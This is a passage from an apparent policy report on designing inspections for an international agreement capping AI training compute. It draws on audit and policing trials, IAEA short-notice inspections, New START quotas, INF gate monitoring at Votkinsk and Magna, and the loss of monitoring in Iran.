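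Spending fell by 15% when officials had strong reason to expect an audit. Wong found no measurable change when they thought an audit less likely. Wong attributes the fall to reduced theft, because audit reports and other records don't fit the alternative explanations. From these responses, Wong estimates that telling each official in advance whether they would be audited would have saved $35 million compared with surprise audits, or about 16% of the programme's annual spending in that setting. This figure is a model projection, since the auditors never tried the policy.

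Wong gives the example of officials who stop stealing only if they are at least 80% sure of being audited. If the auditors can visit half of the officials and don't announce whom they will visit, every official faces a 50% risk and keeps stealing. If the auditors tell half of the officials to expect a visit, that half stops. They could do better by telling five officials in eight that they face an 80% risk, for the same reason that 10 inspectors can protect a list of 49 halls.

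Wong also concludes that auditors should visit everyone once before returning to anyone. This seems to contradict the earlier advice to draw each month's inspection from all 60 data centres, so that an operator who has just had a visit can't relax. The advice differs because a government that controls all 60 data centres can put a forbidden run in whichever one the inspectors have just left, whereas an Indian official presumably can't steal from a colleague's budget when their own audit is due.

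The Belgian drivers couldn't easily avoid the checks either. Leaving the motorway meant using country roads with traffic lights and speed limits of 50 to 90 kilometres an hour, which would have taken longer than slowing down. Eeckhout and colleagues say that crackdowns work only if people can't easily move from the group with a high risk of being checked to the group with a low risk, just as the citizens in their example can't change their eye colour. A training job is much easier to move, at least between halls with similar chips and the same owner. An announced crackdown on one company or country is more promising because the others can't take its place, although the target could still try to rent capacity from them.

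### Hidden evidence and tip-offs

Inspectees can learn to hide the evidence of a violation, and each visit teaches them something about how inspectors work. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, model a market vendor who can sell illegal fish openly, sell it with precautions or not sell it at all. If the vendor expects a visit with probability *p*, selling openly is worth

*V − p × K*

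Precautions cost *c* and let the vendor escape the fine with probability *h*, so selling with precautions is worth

*V − p × K × (1 − h) − c*

In the model, *h* rises with the number of visits the vendor has already had. Another visit makes the vendor expect more inspections, but it also makes precautions more effective. With V = 1 and K = 5, a 20% risk is enough to stop open selling. If precautions cost 0.1 and work half the time, it takes a 36% risk to stop the vendor.

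Tip-offs weaken deterrence in a similar way. If a state learns about one visit in four early enough to clean up, the inspector has to visit with about 27% probability to reach the 20% threshold.

Even without a leak, an inspectee may be able to predict a visit. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) studies inspectors who use records of past violations to decide when and how intensively to check. When New York City used data this way to find illegally divided homes, the share of inspections that led to an order to vacate rose from 13% to over 70%.

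In one model of inspections, an inspector who stops checking whenever things look safe does no better in the long run than one who ignores the data, because stopping means missing any later change for the worse. A more far-sighted inspector keeps checking to get new information, which reduces violations. This advantage disappears if the parties being inspected can see the same records and predict what the inspector will do. The result is a reason for an inspectorate to keep secret the intelligence behind any extra visits. It doesn't weaken the case for publishing an inspection rate, because the inspector in the model can't commit to a plan in advance.

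AI developers would have similar opportunities to prepare. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a predictable schedule may give a developer time to curate documents or influence how staff behave. It considers four ways to time an assessment: at the developer's discretion, at regular intervals, after a specified event, or at random without notice. A weakness of assessments triggered by events is that the developer has to tell the evaluators that the event has happened. The four can be combined, for example by holding regular reviews and adding others when the risk changes.

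### Two trials of unpredictable checks

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak tested their model in Chile, which bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, every September. In 2015 the national fisheries service let them set its inspection schedule at outdoor markets. Vendors there travel in groups, called circuits, that visit different markets on fixed days of the week. Of the 106 circuits in the trial, 83 received inspections. The researchers randomly assigned 39 of the 83 to a predictable schedule, with visits at the same times each week, and 44 to an unpredictable one. They also assigned 34 of the 83 to two visits a week and the other 49 to one. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

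Inspection records can't show what vendors do when no inspector is there, so the researchers sent 29 mystery shoppers to try to buy hake. They told the shoppers to ask for it even if none was on display. The researchers never told the authorities which vendors had offered to sell, so the visits did not lead to penalties.

Unpredictable inspections reduced the chance that a stall had hake for sale by 19.2 percentage points relative to the control group. Predictable inspections reduced it by 6.0 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the two is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036). Vendors on predictable schedules seem to have moved their sales to the days and markets that inspectors didn't visit. The evidence for this shift is weaker than for the main result because the fisheries service chose which market in each circuit to inspect, partly for practical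 reasons.

The effect of frequency is less certain. One visit a week reduced the availability of hake by 16.2 points and two visits by only 7.0. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that vendors who saw inspectors more often learned to evade them sooner, but a gap this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28). In simulations of their model, more frequent inspection does worse for a time but better in the long run. The trial lasted a month, so it can't settle how often inspectors should visit under a treaty that runs for years.

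Some vendors hid their hake in a cooler behind the stall. Others put it on ice and said they had frozen it before the ban, an excuse inspectors tended to accept. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were using one of these tricks. Across inspected markets without a publicity campaign, fresh hake on open display became 17.8 percentage points less common. When the researchers also counted hidden and "frozen" hake, the reduction was 13.0 points and no longer statistically significant, so inspectors who counted only fresh hake on open display would have overestimated their success.

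*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, 2019) reports a trial in Rajasthan, another Indian state, that tested whether police should keep drink-driving checkpoints in one place or move them around. A pilot in 2010 covered 40 police stations, and the main trial in 2011 covered 183. Some stations always put their checkpoint on the road where they expected to catch the most drunk drivers. Others rotated it among their three best roads in an order the researchers had set in advance, and a control group had no programme. The stations with checkpoints were supposed to hold them one, two or three nights a week. The police didn't announce the locations, so drivers had to discover the pattern.

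During the campaign and the following three months, night accidents fell by 17% and night deaths by 25% across all the stations with checkpoints. The abstract attributes these reductions to rotating checkpoints alone, but the detailed results show that rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 29% and night deaths by 30%. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. The difference between fixed and rotating checkpoints was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. All these results come from a programme in which the police held only about 63% of the planned checkpoints.

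The number of drivers caught helps explain the difference. At fixed sites, the police caught fewer drunk drivers per night when they held checkpoints more often, which suggests that drivers were taking other roads. The number didn't fall in this way at rotating sites. In the first two weeks, fixed checkpoints held once a week caught more drunk drivers than rotating ones, as one would expect on the best road. Those held two or more times a week had no such advantage, even in that period. A government planning a forbidden training run would have much more reason than a driver to study the inspectors' habits, and many more people to do it.

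Inspectors can also give away the timing of a check by visiting too regularly. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, studied US nursing homes, where inspectors usually arrive without notice but often follow a predictable schedule. The homes reduce their efforts after an inspection and increase them as the next one approaches, and patients' survival follows the same pattern. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, warns more generally that firms may comply only when they believe an inspection is likely. A treaty inspector who visits each data centre about once a year could create the same cycle without announcing a date.

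### Random or regular dates?

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator that inspects a firm both to keep it working hard and to find out how good its product is. In this model, inspections should come at regular intervals if information matters most, because a visit soon after the last one is unlikely to reveal much new. If incentives matter most, they should come at random, with the same chance at every moment, so that the firm never knows it is safe from inspection.

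If both matter, the best plan combines scheduled and random inspections. After each inspection, the firm gets a holiday, a fixed period without inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the others at random times. A firm can't safely neglect its product during the holiday, because the loss of quality may still be there at the next inspection. A data centre should get a holiday only if inspectors could also detect a forbidden run afterwards, either because the run would still be going when the holiday ended or because it would leave evidence.

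The date of a visit matters much less if evidence of cheating lasts. In theory, regular and random visits deter cheating equally well if every inspection reveals any earlier cheating, for example through power records that the operator can't alter, and if only a failed inspection can end the arrangement.

This changes if cheating might end the arrangement in some other way, such as by causing an accident. A cheat who expects the arrangement to end soon has less reason to worry about an inspection next year. Random dates then deter more cheating for the same cost, because some visits come early. The opposite holds for a start-up spending an investor's money. If its founders waste the money, the project takes longer, and inspections on fixed dates are the cheapest way to deter such waste.

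Inspections often miss things, however, and one repeated too soon may miss the same thing again. This is a reason to leave some time between visits, even when their dates are random. Even if the evidence lasts, a yearly inspection may discover a forbidden run months after it has finished.

The findings from India, Belgium and Chile conflict less than they seem to. The Chilean trial favoured unpredictable visits, but Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model is consistent with Lazear's conclusion about scarce inspectors. In the model, unpredictable visits work better in the long run if there are enough inspectors to deter sales in every market, and concentrating on one market works better if there aren't. The Belgian and Jharkhand results favour announcing checks in advance, but in both places it was hard to commit the same offence elsewhere. The Chilean vendors could switch markets and the Rajasthan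 drivers could switch roads, and in both trials the less predictable checks worked better.

The best way to run checks also depends on what people already believe about the police. Duflo and colleagues used their results to simulate other campaigns against drink-driving in Rajasthan, where checkpoints had been very rare. Given drivers' initial beliefs, the best campaign would have lasted 82 days, with 35% of the checkpoints on the most popular road. If earlier campaigns had taught drivers what to expect, the best one would have lasted only 21 days, with 75% of the checkpoints on that road. Announcing the start of a campaign would have stopped drink-driving completely among drivers with such experience, but would have had only a moderate effect on drivers without it. Countries would likewise have no experience of a new treaty inspectorate, which would have no record to make its announcements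 believable.

A state can choose where and when to run a job in its own data centres, so they resemble the Chilean markets more than the Belgian motorways. An inspector checking a cap on training runs should therefore keep the hall and date of each visit secret, and vary the gaps between visits so that the state can't predict the next one. The inspector can safely publish a list of the halls it might visit if the list includes every hall that could take part in a forbidden run. Undeclared sites can't be on the list, so the inspector has to find them by other means.

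## How have arms inspectors made short-notice inspections work?

Nuclear inspectors can keep the dates of their visits unpredictable while being open about how often they will come. Plant operators commit to a record before they know whether anyone will check it, and inspectors then arrive at short notice on randomly chosen dates. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert civilian nuclear material to build them, adopted this method because it couldn't afford to station inspectors permanently at every large plant.

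### How much notice a government gets

Under the IAEA's standard agreement, which dates from 1971, a government gets at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%. Most other sites, including power reactors, get a week. The notice names the inspectors, the site and the period of the visit. The government can reject inspectors the agency proposes and send officials to accompany those it accepts.

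The paragraph after the notice periods in the agreement lets the IAEA make some routine inspections without notice, using random sampling. Where practicable, the agency tells the government its general programme, including roughly when it expects to inspect, but not the dates of the unannounced visits. Henry Sokolski's *IAEA Inspections and Safegaurds* leaves out this paragraph and cites the notice periods as evidence that the agency's visits are "hardly surprising".

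Countries can also sign an Additional Protocol, which opens more places to inspectors. The agency's board approved it in 1997. According to IAEA guidance, the normal notice under the protocol is 24 hours. It falls to two hours when inspectors already at a site ask to see another part of it, and can be shorter in exceptional cases. The request must be in writing and give reasons, and the visit must happen during working hours unless the government agrees otherwise.

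The standard agreement also limits the total amount of routine inspection. For reactors and sealed stores, the limit is one sixth of a person-year per facility, added up across the country, so a country with 12 reactors faces at most two person-years of inspection. The agency can divide this total unevenly, although the government can ask for talks if it thinks a few sites are getting too much attention. A national limit reassures the government, but the operator of any one reactor cannot use it to work out that the year's inspections there are over.

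### Why the agency turned to random visits

In the early 1980s, the number of plants under inspection was growing but the inspection budget was not. Sanborn and Lu, in *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, explain that the agency couldn't save money by skipping countries it trusted, because it had to treat all plants of the same type alike. One specialist concluded in 1987 that the agency would have to double the amount of material each inspector covered per day. With random selection, it could do less work at each plant and still have some chance of detection at every one.

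The agency has remained short of money since then. Sokolski calculates that the plutonium and highly enriched uranium under inspection grew more than sixfold between 1984 and 2004, while the budget barely doubled. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, puts the agency's annual budget for inspections and related checks at little more than 3% of the New York police budget.

Consultants who met in 1991 accepted the technical case for random inspection but worried about putting it into practice. They asked how the agency would keep its plans confidential, how the change would affect inspectors' morale, and what the agency should report about a plant that wasn't selected. The last question matters for assurance because, if inspectors haven't visited a site, they can tell other governments at most that its operator faced a known risk of a visit.

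### The mailbox method

At a large fuel plant, scheduled visits miss every item that arrives and leaves between them. A paper by Gordon and Sanborn in 1984 proposed the mailbox declaration to deal with this at enrichment plants, which receive and ship uranium in cylinders. Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues (2019), in *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, describe how it works in practice:

1. The operator records each cylinder's weight, enrichment, identification number and production date, usually on an IAEA computer at the plant. The operator can't change the entry afterwards.
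2. The operator keeps the cylinder on site for an agreed period.
3. The agency has a list of possible inspection dates, spaced so that every cylinder is on site for at least one of them. It draws the actual dates at random and keeps them secret.
4. The inspector arrives, measures cylinders that are on site and compares them with the declaration.

The textbook does not explain why the declaration must be irrevocable. If operators could edit it, a dishonest one would enter false figures and correct them when an inspector arrived. When the entry is fixed, an operator has to decide whether to risk declaring false figures before learning whether there will be an inspection.

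Suppose inspections are possible on one date a week for 26 weeks, and the agency draws eight of those dates. A cylinder on site for only one date has a 31% chance of being there during an inspection. If the operator makes false declarations in five different weeks, the chance that an inspector comes in at least one of them is 87%. The operator would do better to put all the false declarations in a single week, where the risk is still 31%. The method therefore works best when a violation needs more material than the plant handles in a week, because the operator then has to spread the false declarations over several weeks.

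### Three trials at fuel plants

In 1989–90, the IAEA tested short-notice inspections at a General Electric plant in the United States that made reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for bombs. Inspectors arrived on two hours' notice. They wanted to verify all the material that entered and left, but they couldn't measure finished fuel assemblies, so they measured the rods and followed them as far as possible through assembly. The agency reported that it had missed its goal because it had not put every condition for the method in place. Sanborn and Lu think the lack of a mailbox declaration was one of the problems.

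The second trial, at a Westinghouse plant in 1993, used a mailbox. The operator faxed declarations to the IAEA and entered them on a computer designed to reveal tampering. Inspectors made eight random visits in about six months and checked uranium cylinders and finished assemblies. The trial largely succeeded, but a small percentage of items left the plant or went into production before inspectors could check them.

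ABB Atom's plant in Sweden avoided this problem in 1995–96 by making almost all its material available and declaring each week's activity in advance. Inspectors could reach the production area within 30 minutes. They checked the material in batches, each made for one customer, and relied mostly on laboratory analysis of samples. As a result, an operator could have hidden a shortage by moving material between batches, and the inspectors couldn't afford enough samples for an adequate chance of finding defects. The trial's own report was still very optimistic, and the operator liked the new system.

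These operators were cooperating, so the trials showed that the procedure could fit into a working factory, but not that it would stop a determined cheat. Japan later used it routinely. In *Modification of Short Notice Random Inspection approach for LEU fuel handling facility*, Kumakura uses the theory of inspector leadership to argue that the number of visits there could change to reflect the extra deterrence from unpredictable timing.

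### How many items to check

Once inside, inspectors rarely have time to check everything. Suppose a data centre should hold 10,000 AI chips, but its owner has removed 100 and put dummies in their places. A randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of being real. The chance that 300 randomly chosen chips are all real is about

*0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%*

so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. The share that is missing matters far more than the size of the data centre. If 1,000 of the 10,000 chips are missing, about 30 checks give the same 95% chance, but if only ten are missing, it takes about 2,600. Losses that small matter little to a compute agreement.

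The calculation holds only if inspectors can tell a real chip from a fake and every item is available for selection. If inspectors recognise a fake only half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding one, and about 600 are needed to get back to 95%. In the Westinghouse trial, an operator who knew which items would leave early could have put all the false ones among them, and inspectors sampling the rest would have found none.

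A government with 100 data centres of this size could obtain 10,000 chips by taking 1% from each. One visit with 300 checks would then have a 95% chance of finding that chips were missing, whichever data centre the inspector chose. If the government instead emptied one data centre, any inspector who went there would notice, but a single visit would have only a 1% chance of being to that one. It is better to split the 300 checks evenly among ten visits to different data centres. This would be just as likely to detect 1% missing from every data centre, and would raise the chance of finding an emptied one to 10%.

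Travel and equipment setup limit how much inspectors can use short-notice inspections. A 1988 study by Markin, reviewed by Sanborn and Lu, found that when each visit has a fixed cost, an inspectorate may detect more by checking a random selection of plants than by inspecting every plant a little.

An owner could also borrow items from one site to fill gaps at another while inspectors are counting. The IAEA dealt with this in Canada during a four-year trial reported in 1987. Inspectors counted fresh uranium fuel at four processing plants and a large number of reactors at almost the same time, and used some unannounced visits to cover cases where the dates didn't match. The coordination took eight extra inspection days a year, while checking each transfer between the sites would have taken between 250 and 1,000. The same method could work for a chip registry, since a chip can't be in two data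 centres on the same day.

### Catching a plant in the act

Counting equipment doesn't show whether its owner is using it for something forbidden. Centrifuges in enrichment plants can make either reactor fuel or bomb material, and operators can convert some plants quickly. In 1983 the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, in which countries with centrifuge technology worked with the IAEA and its European counterpart, agreed on random unannounced visits to the halls that house the centrifuges. Inspectors were to make an average of four to 12 visits a year, depending on the plant and how long its owner would need to convert it and make enough material for a weapon.

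Misuse of a centrifuge hall resembles a forbidden training run at a declared data centre. If inspectors visit a data centre at random times, at a steady average rate of four visits a year, they have a 63% chance of visiting at least once during a three-month run. At 12 visits a year, the chance is 95%. If inspectors can recognise the run, even four visits a year would give a chance of detection well above the 20% threshold in the earlier examples. But four visits a year to each of 60 data centres would mean 240 visits, four times as many as those examples required.

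### Who finds out that inspectors are coming

A government often learns about a surprise visit before the plant's operators do. Rosenthal and colleagues note that airlines may have to send passenger lists to the authorities, and border officials can see who has arrived. Some plants are also far from the nearest airport, which leaves time to warn the operators, who can then delay inspectors at the gate while staff remove evidence.

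Even cooperative countries have rules that slow inspectors down. The Swiss government's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021* (2021) gives plants up to two hours to admit unannounced inspectors. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, forbids operators to admit an inspector until it has confirmed the inspector's credentials.

Stationing inspectors in the country removes some of the signs that an inspection is coming. The IAEA has field offices in Canada and Japan, and its staff can travel freely through much of Europe. Resident inspectors at a group of plutonium plants in Japan can carry out random checks on about two hours' notice.

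How much damage a leak does depends on what the inspectee can fix before the inspectors arrive. In two hours, an inspectee probably couldn't bring 1,000 diverted chips back from another country and install them, but it could easily stop a training job. Inspectors would then have to rely on records the operator couldn't alter, such as computing logs submitted as mailbox declarations. Longer delays give the inspectee time to change more. In one instance in 2004, Iran refused to let the IAEA take samples until it had dismantled equipment at one site and renovated another.

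### Protecting secrets during a visit

The Additional Protocol lets a government ask for managed access, which means limiting what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, safety or information about weapons. For example, the government can choose the inspectors' route through a building, as long as they can still understand what the building is for. These limits must not prevent the agency from establishing that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

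Governments have accepted visits to very sensitive places on terms like these. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker thinks AI companies' secrecy concerns could become as manageable, but only after engineers develop secure ways to check chips without exposing the data and software on them. Until then, an operator could use managed access to keep inspectors away from the machines they needed to examine.

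### New START's annual quotas

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) lists ten "Type One" inspections, at sites with deployed weapons, and eight "Type Two" inspections, at sites with only non-deployed ones. The earlier START I treaty had allowed 28, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that some New START inspections gathered information that had previously required two separate inspections.

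START I covered 70 sites in four countries and New START covered 35 in Russia, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Inspections per site therefore rose from 0.40 to 0.51 a year, or about 29%. Supporters said New START provided almost twice as many inspections per site, but the rate doubles only if each Type One inspection counts as two.

*Air & Space Forces Magazine* reported that each country used all 18 of its inspections in the first year. In the second year, American inspectors had made nine of their ten Type One visits by October, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. Because the quota was fixed, Russia knew that its bases with deployed weapons would get at most one more visit before the quota renewed in February. That probably mattered less for missiles than it would for AI, because a hidden missile,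 unlike a training run, is still there the following year.

The treaty expired in February 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026), and nothing has replaced it. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep to the main limits while the two governments worked on a new agreement (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement included no steps towards limiting arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

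### Why nobody has used challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members a stronger right on paper. Any member can demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused country can't refuse. No member has ever demanded one, but governments have prepared for them. In the United States, *22 USC 6724* has separate rules for notifying a site's owner of routine and challenge inspections.

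The political risk of making an accusation is a likely reason governments didn't request inspections, though this is hard to prove. Suppose an accuser gains 1 from exposing a violation and loses 3, through embarrassment and retaliation, if the inspection finds nothing. It then needs to be more than 75% sure that inspectors will find a violation before it requests an inspection. A government that is only suspicious will stay quiet, and one that is sure enough to ask may already have enough evidence to act without an inspection. The accused may also have time to remove the evidence before inspectors arrive, in which case the inspection will seem to clear it.

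The IAEA's experience with special inspections supports this explanation. The agency can request one when the information a country provides and the agency's routine inspections leave important questions unanswered, but it rarely has. Rosenthal and colleagues describe two cases from 1993. North Korea refused the inspection. Romania's new government invited one to deal with plutonium that the previous regime had produced in secret, so nobody had to accuse the new government.

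In 2007 Israel bombed a secret reactor in Syria instead of reporting it to the IAEA. The Belfer Center explains that Israel was unwilling to let its security depend on an uncertain process at the agency and the UN Security Council. Syria cleaned up the site, allowed one visit and then refused any more, but the agency never requested a special inspection. Many observers think that this decision has made special inspections harder to use in future.

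A refused request can still be useful. When North Korea refused, a technical discrepancy became a public breach of its agreement, which led the agency's board to report the country to the Security Council. This did not stop North Korea from eventually building nuclear weapons, because enforcement was up to other governments.

Inspectors visit suspicious sites much more often under the Additional Protocol, which Baker notes makes such visits politically easier. The agency normally asks the country to explain an inconsistency before requesting access, and many of its other visits don't require any suspicion. New START's quotas also made visits easier to request. Each side expected the other to use its 18 inspections, so choosing a particular base didn't amount to an accusation.

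A compute agreement could apply the same idea to undeclared sites by letting each party make a few visits a year to buildings of its choice without giving a reason. Governments would probably want managed access in return, because a rival could use such visits to look for secrets. The inspectors would also have to know which buildings to choose. The IAEA has limited information of its own about secret sites and depends partly on tips from national intelligence agencies.

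## What can declared continuous monitoring see, and what does it miss?

Declared continuous monitoring can show what leaves a building, or what the machines inside are doing, at any hour. It can't show what happens in places without instruments, and it works only as long as the host leaves it running. Arms inspectors have used it at missile factories in the Soviet Union and the United States and at nuclear plants in Iran, with very different results.

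### Keeping an unbroken record

After counting the uranium cylinders in a store, an inspector can put a seal on the door that shows whether anyone has opened it. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the inspector can rely on the earlier count. Cameras cover equipment that staff need to keep using. Automatic sensors take measurements, such as how far a plant is enriching its uranium.

Together these instruments provide continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that nothing has moved or changed since the last inspection. According to an article from Georgia Tech, later access won't necessarily reveal what happened during a gap in the record.

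How much a gap in monitoring matters depends on what the inspectors were tracking. If a store held 100 numbered cylinders before the gap and holds the same 100 afterwards, a recount mostly repairs the record. But if a camera was counting the machines a workshop made, inspectors can't recover the number on a later visit, because the machines have left. Computing is more like the workshop. After a three-month gap, inspectors could recount the chips in a data centre, but they couldn't learn from the count whether the chips had been used for a forbidden training run during those months.

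A gap in the record is also evidence of cheating, because a host that wants to cheat in front of a camera has to interfere with the camera first. This evidence is weaker if honest hosts often have gaps too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a host is cheating, and that a cheating host would have a gap 60% of the time and an honest host 5% of the time, through accidents and power cuts. After a gap, the chance that the host is cheating rises to 57%. If honest hosts also switch off cameras during political quarrels, so that 30% of them have gaps, the chance rises only to 18%. Backup power and duplicate cameras therefore protect the data and also make any remaining gap stronger evidence of cheating, because accidental gaps become less likely.

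### The factory gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how, from July 1988, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the gate of one factory on the other's territory, day and night, for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals whose factory had assembled banned SS-20 missiles. The Soviets went to Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. Both teams could watch the exits and patrol the fence, but neither could enter the plant.

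The Americans had the harder job because Votkinsk still assembled a legal missile, the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled that of the SS-20. Both missiles travelled in similar canisters on similar railcars. One difference was the length of the second stage, 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. Inspectors could weigh and measure any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile. The treaty also let them X-ray the missile inside its canister with a system called CargoScan. Eight times a year, they could choose a missile at random and look inside the open canister.

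Without the scanner, the eight openings would have been a weak check. If the factory shipped 80 missiles a year and one was a disguised SS-20, eight random openings would have a 10% chance of finding it. If ten were disguised, the chance of finding at least one would be 67%. A scanner that examined every railcar could catch the first disguised missile.

At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week, and Soviet inspectors watched or inspected every one as it left. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, the United States had to declare any vehicle large enough to carry the first stage of a Pershing II. Inspectors then checked the cargo with a measuring tape and a rod. The limits were 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter, until the two governments reduced the length limit to 3.25 metres in December 1989.

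A few American military officers ran the site at Votkinsk, and the contractor Hughes supplied 23 other staff, including engineers, electronics technicians, linguists, medical assistants and chefs. A nurse who arrived in 1991 recalled working 12-hour shifts in a small metal building, watching traffic leave the plant. The 30 Americans lived on about two and a half acres and had to ask a full day ahead for permission to leave. The hosts often refused, and when the Americans did go out, they always had an escort.

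CargoScan caused the most serious dispute. Soviet officials had to approve the equipment and its operating procedures, and CargoScan still wasn't working a year after the treaty took effect. According to The Moscow Times (2015), American opponents of the treaty, such as Senator Jesse Helms, used the delay to argue that nobody could verify peace.

On 1 March 1990, a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant and the American commander asked to scan it. The Soviet side refused because it had not yet accepted that the scanner was ready. Both sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building in the American compound, where inspectors watched it for eight days. On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced it was leaving. The Americans took photographs and asked to see inside the canister, and the Soviet side opened it. Two more railcars left that day after a manual inspection but without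 a scan.

The US Secretary of State protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. The experts spent five days there and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the scanner could do under the treaty. The scanner was operating by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists history. The inspectors couldn't stop the railcars from leaving, but the US government knew immediately which check the Soviets had refused.

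### What the inspectors at the gate could not see

The team at Votkinsk could check only the missiles that left through that gate, so it couldn't tell whether the Soviet army had hidden SS-20s among the SS-25s at its bases. The two governments used satellites to check the bases. Six times in a year, Soviet crews wheeled out the SS-25s and opened the roofs of their garages for 12 hours so that American satellites could photograph them, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989).

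The gate monitoring also had little bearing on the dispute that ended the treaty. INF monitoring at both factories stopped on 31 May 2001, when the inspection rights expired. According to NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, the United States raised concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013 and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. The central dispute concerned a cruise missile, the 9M729, whereas the gate monitoring at Votkinsk covered an assembly plant for ballistic missiles. The two governments also disagreed about the missile's range, which nobody can determine by measuring a canister. Russia refused to let American inspectors examine the missile, according to Reuters' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018).

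### Iran's extra cameras

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA put more cameras and sensors in Iran than its ordinary safeguards agreement with the country required. The extra cameras watched centrifuge production, uranium mines and storage sites, among other places, according to The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*. Inspectors could therefore follow centrifuges and uranium before either reached an enrichment plant.

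The United States later left the deal, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra measures. Under a temporary compromise described by the IAEA (2022), the equipment kept recording, but the recordings stayed under seal in Iran. If Iran returned to the deal, inspectors could open them to recover the record of the missing months. This let Iran withhold the data during a political dispute without destroying it, but in the meantime nobody outside Iran could use the recordings to detect a violation.

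In June 2021, an incident at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj, Iran, damaged some of the monitoring equipment and destroyed data. Iran allowed the IAEA to install replacement cameras that December, but the agency couldn't be certain that the workshop had produced nothing in between.

In June 2022, Iran announced that it would remove the extra monitoring equipment, including 27 cameras. About 40 other cameras would stay because the ordinary safeguards agreement covered them. The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said the removal came "very, very close" to making the record impossible to reconstruct, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

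The agency could still measure uranium at the enrichment plants. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60%, close to weapons grade, at 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this. But the agency couldn't give any figure for Iran's centrifuges, because it hadn't had access to the workshops since February 2021.

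### After the attacks of June 2025

Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement in September set out steps for resuming inspections, but Iran declared it void in November.

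By late February 2026, inspectors had visited all 13 undamaged facilities at least once, except for a power plant in the early stages of construction that held no nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). They had not visited any of the bombed sites. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and from then until November the agency reported inspections only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September.

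Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. They also showed activity at the bombed enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, but the agency said it couldn't confirm the purpose of that activity without going inside the plants.

The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on uranium this highly enriched. By November 2026, inspectors hadn't checked Iran's stock for 17 months. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the agency's board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge over the stock (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The 440.9 kilograms is therefore an estimate of what Iran had on the day of the first attack. The agency can't say how much remains or where it is.

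Even full access might not settle the matter. If inspectors found 400 kilograms, they would have to work out whether the rest was under rubble or somebody had moved it. The gap in monitoring is also an ambiguous signal, because it began with an attack and the agency's own decision to withdraw. Iran's later refusals look more suspicious, but Iran explained them by telling the agency that talks on monitoring couldn't go ahead while the United States was threatening its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential.

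### Does monitoring push cheating elsewhere?

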